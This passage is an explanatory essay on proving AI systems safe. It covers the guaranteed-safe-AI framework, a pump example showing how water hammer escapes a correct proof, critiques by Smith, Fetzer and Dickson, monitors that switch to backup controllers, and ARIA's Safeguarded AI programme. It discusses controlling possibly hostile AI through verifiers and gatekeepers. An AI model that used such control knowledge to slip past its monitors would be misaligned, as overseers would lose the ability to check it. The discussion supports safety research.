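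This reasoning works for a fully described computer, because one could in principle check every state and either find a breach or complete the proof. But even 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. That is too many to check one by one, so a proof may exist that nobody has found. The theorem also applies only to the formal description. If the description leaves out heat, a valid proof doesn't rule out an attack that overheats the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro list formal models of hardware, tamper detection and sensors among the problems still to solve, and their guarantee depends on solving them.

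### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, sets out a more flexible framework. It defines a *guaranteed safe AI* system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a limit on the probability of failure.

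Each part has a scale, and a higher level would provide more safety if someone achieved it:

| Part | Level 0 | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
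| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. At level 8, the output of a verifier that has run for a limited time can still show how much it hasn't covered. One system can also mix levels, for example by using a very rigorous model of its sensors and a less rigorous one of the people around it.

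### A pump that never commands more than 5 bar

Suppose an AI system runs a water pump in a factory. It requests a pressure r, and a small controller sends the pump the command c, both in bar:

c = min(r, 5)

The specification is that the pump controller never commands more than 5 bar. If r is at most 5, then c equals r. Otherwise, c is 5. Both cases meet the specification, so the proof is complete.

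The proof covers every possible request, so it holds even if the AI system is a neural network that nobody understands, or a hostile one. The proof needs no world model, because the rule concerns only the controller's output. The guarantee depends on little beyond the correctness of the underlying software and hardware.

"No one is injured" is a rule about what happens after the command. To prove it, one would need at least these extra assumptions:

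1. The pump delivers roughly the pressure that the controller commands.
2. Nothing else raises the pressure in the pipe.
3. The pipe and its joints can withstand the pressure, even when they are old and corroded.
4. Low pressure is harmless. If the pipe supplies fire sprinklers, a command of 0 bar obeys the limit but could cost lives.
5. People behave as the model expects. A worker who loosens a joint could get hurt even at 5 bar.
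6. The model includes every other hazard, such as electric shocks and wet floors.
7. The specification defines which injuries count, over what period, and when the pump is their cause. Otherwise a worker who trips on the stairs would violate it.
8. All of this stays true as parts wear out and people replace equipment.

The second assumption can fail if someone suddenly shuts a valve. The moving water stops abruptly and sends a pressure wave back through the pipe, an effect called water hammer. The rise in pressure is the water's density times the speed of the wave times the speed the water loses. In a steel pipe the wave travels at about 1,200 metres per second, so if the water was moving at 1 metre per second:

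1,000 × 1,200 × 1 = 1,200,000 pascals, or 12 bar

The pressure can therefore reach 17 bar, and a pipe built for 10 could burst. The proof about the controller would still be correct.

### Smith and Fetzer

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith described the same problem long before anyone proposed such proofs for AI. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. The officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

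Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a correctness proof would probably not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world, and a proof shows only that the two agree. Smith proposes calling this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. If the model leaves out the moon, both the program and the specification will too. Simulations have the same weakness. If nobody includes sudden valve closures in the pump's simulator, it won't produce water hammer no matter how many times it is run.

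Smith adds that no theory covers the relation between a model and the world. That is a good reason not to expect a proof of it, but people can still gather evidence. For example, an engineer can shut a valve, measure the pressure and correct the model. Smith also accepts that trying to prove a program correct is useful because it makes people state their model. If the warning system's designers had written "every strong echo comes from a missile", a reviewer might have questioned it.

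Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, concludes that no proof can completely guarantee how a program will perform on a machine. One can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process. For the pump, min(r, 5) is certainly at most 5, but we need evidence to judge whether a particular chip computes min(r, 5).

Fetzer's article caused an angry debate. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published it, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer said that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The letter's defence works for ordinary verification, but it doesn't help Tegmark and Omohundro, who want an absolute guarantee and describe violations of a provable contract as provably physically impossible.

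Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend a textbook by Nancy Leveson, an expert on engineering safety who shares Smith's doubts. Leveson writes, in a passage that egdaylight quotes on a blog, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, better proofs that programs meet their requirements would prevent few accidents, unless writing the proofs also exposed the unsafe requirements.

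### Dickson's objections to guaranteed safe AI

Some people who like formal verification also think its supporters promise too much. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says many papers "substantially over-claim". Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the most detailed case against the two proposals.

Dickson's first argument is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so they can at best provide guarantees about rough approximations of the world. Before the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make its landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, about half of which have failed. If verification had removed all of that risk,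 the failure rate would have fallen from 50% to about 40%, which is a useful improvement but far from a guarantee.

The second argument is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed data about a real body as a starting point. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

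This argument is strong against a promise that no DNA sequence from a machine will ever harm anyone, but weaker against narrower rules. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a body. A dangerous variant that isn't on the list would still get through, as might harmless-looking pieces that someone joins together later. In a more ambitious example, they propose that an AI system verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a limit, but they don't explain where a sufficiently accurate biological model would come from.

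Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, which it now does, but not to help enough with modeling the world until it was already superintelligent. The agents that verified Signal's library also wrote a formal description of the processor, which is a kind of world model. But people designed the processor and documented its instructions, and nobody has comparable documentation for the human body.

The buyer of a DNA synthesiser also can't easily tell whether it is the machine that the proof describes. Software users can check this by comparing hashes, but a machine has no hash, and even a careful inspection could miss a hidden change to a circuit.

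A more philosophical objection seems less serious. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

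### Limits on probability

Dalrymple and colleagues don't insist on certainty. Suppose that at each step the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, whatever happened before. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model of the pump has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given minute, the chance that the pump injures no one is at least 87% over a day, but the guarantee falls to 36% over a week. The actual chance may well be higher, since most errors in a model don't injure anyone. But to guarantee 99.9% over a year, the engineers would need ε, the chance of error per minute, to be about 1 in 525 million.

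A proof can't establish ε, the probability that the model makes an error in any given minute. If the model makes no errors in N minutes of observation, statisticians can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is below about 3/N. Showing that ε is below about two in a billion would therefore take about 1.6 billion minutes, or 3,000 years, without an error. A manufacturer with 3,000 identical pumps could collect that much data in one year, but the developer of a new kind of AI system couldn't. Even the manufacturer's figure would apply only to similar conditions, and an attacker would deliberately look for different ones.

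In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that highly capable AI should be illegal without at least a quantitative safety limit, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without one. The comparison is sensible, but drug limits come largely from trials on people, not from proofs about biology.

### Cautious models

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can also include a whole range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier must then prove that the rule holds for every behaviour in that range, including the worst.

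For the pump, the model could allow anyone to shut the valve at any moment. Suppose the pump exceeds its command by at most 1 bar and the water moves at no more than v metres per second. The highest pressure is then:

5 + 1 + 12v

At 1 metre per second this is 18 bar, so a pipe that withstands 20 bar won't burst, whatever people do with the valve. If the pipe withstands only 10 bar, v can be at most a third of a metre per second, and the factory gets a third as much water. It could instead install a valve that closes slowly. This kind of caution works well when engineers can change the equipment. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because people might do almost anything with its advice, and refusing to answer might be the only provably safe option.

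A pessimistic model can still leave something out. The calculation assumes the pipe is full of water, but trapped air can cause higher peaks.

In response to the suspicion that the world is too complicated to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complex, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model can be accurate enough to carry out one harmful plan without covering every path to harm, as a guarantee requires.

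Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Tests are still necessary because they can reveal hazards that nobody thought to write down. Smith calls a proof "at best added insurance" beside real-life experience, and Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend combining proofs with other methods.

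### Monitoring for departures from the model

A system can also check its world model while it runs. If the pump's sensors show a pressure that should be impossible according to the model, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and the backup keep the system safe, which is easier than verifying the main AI system.

This works for slow changes, such as a leak that gets worse over several days, but water hammer is too fast. If the valve is 600 metres from the pump, the wave takes half a second to reach a sensor at the pump, and by then the pipe near the valve has already taken the full pressure. The backup also needs a safe state to move to. Switching off the pump is fine if it fills a tank, but not if it supplies the sprinklers during a fire. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car, which can't simply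 turn off its controller on the road.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which had a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI clarification questions*. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* compares the intended guarantees with those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

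In the first version of the programme's thesis, from early 2024, ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

The second version, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), dated 20 May 2026, starts instead from the problem that AI agents now produce software much faster than anyone can verify it. The programme aims to close this gap by using AI to greatly increase the speed, scale and scope of mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann, who directs the programme and helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives two reasons for the change: AI has advanced faster than expected, and a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA therefore cancelled the programme's machine-learning section and put the £18 million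 meant for adapting AI models into verification tools instead. The applications will start with cybersecurity, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because many of its rules are more like the 5-bar limit than "no one is injured". Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Proofs can therefore protect a physical machine against some threats, although nobody proved that the helicopter wouldn't crash.

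ARIA's thesis still includes the physical world, mentioning power grids, medical devices and transport, with guarantees "relative to a formal model". It leaves open the problem of matching a proof to the right system. For scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, for example, Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. Smith proposed similar wording in 1985.
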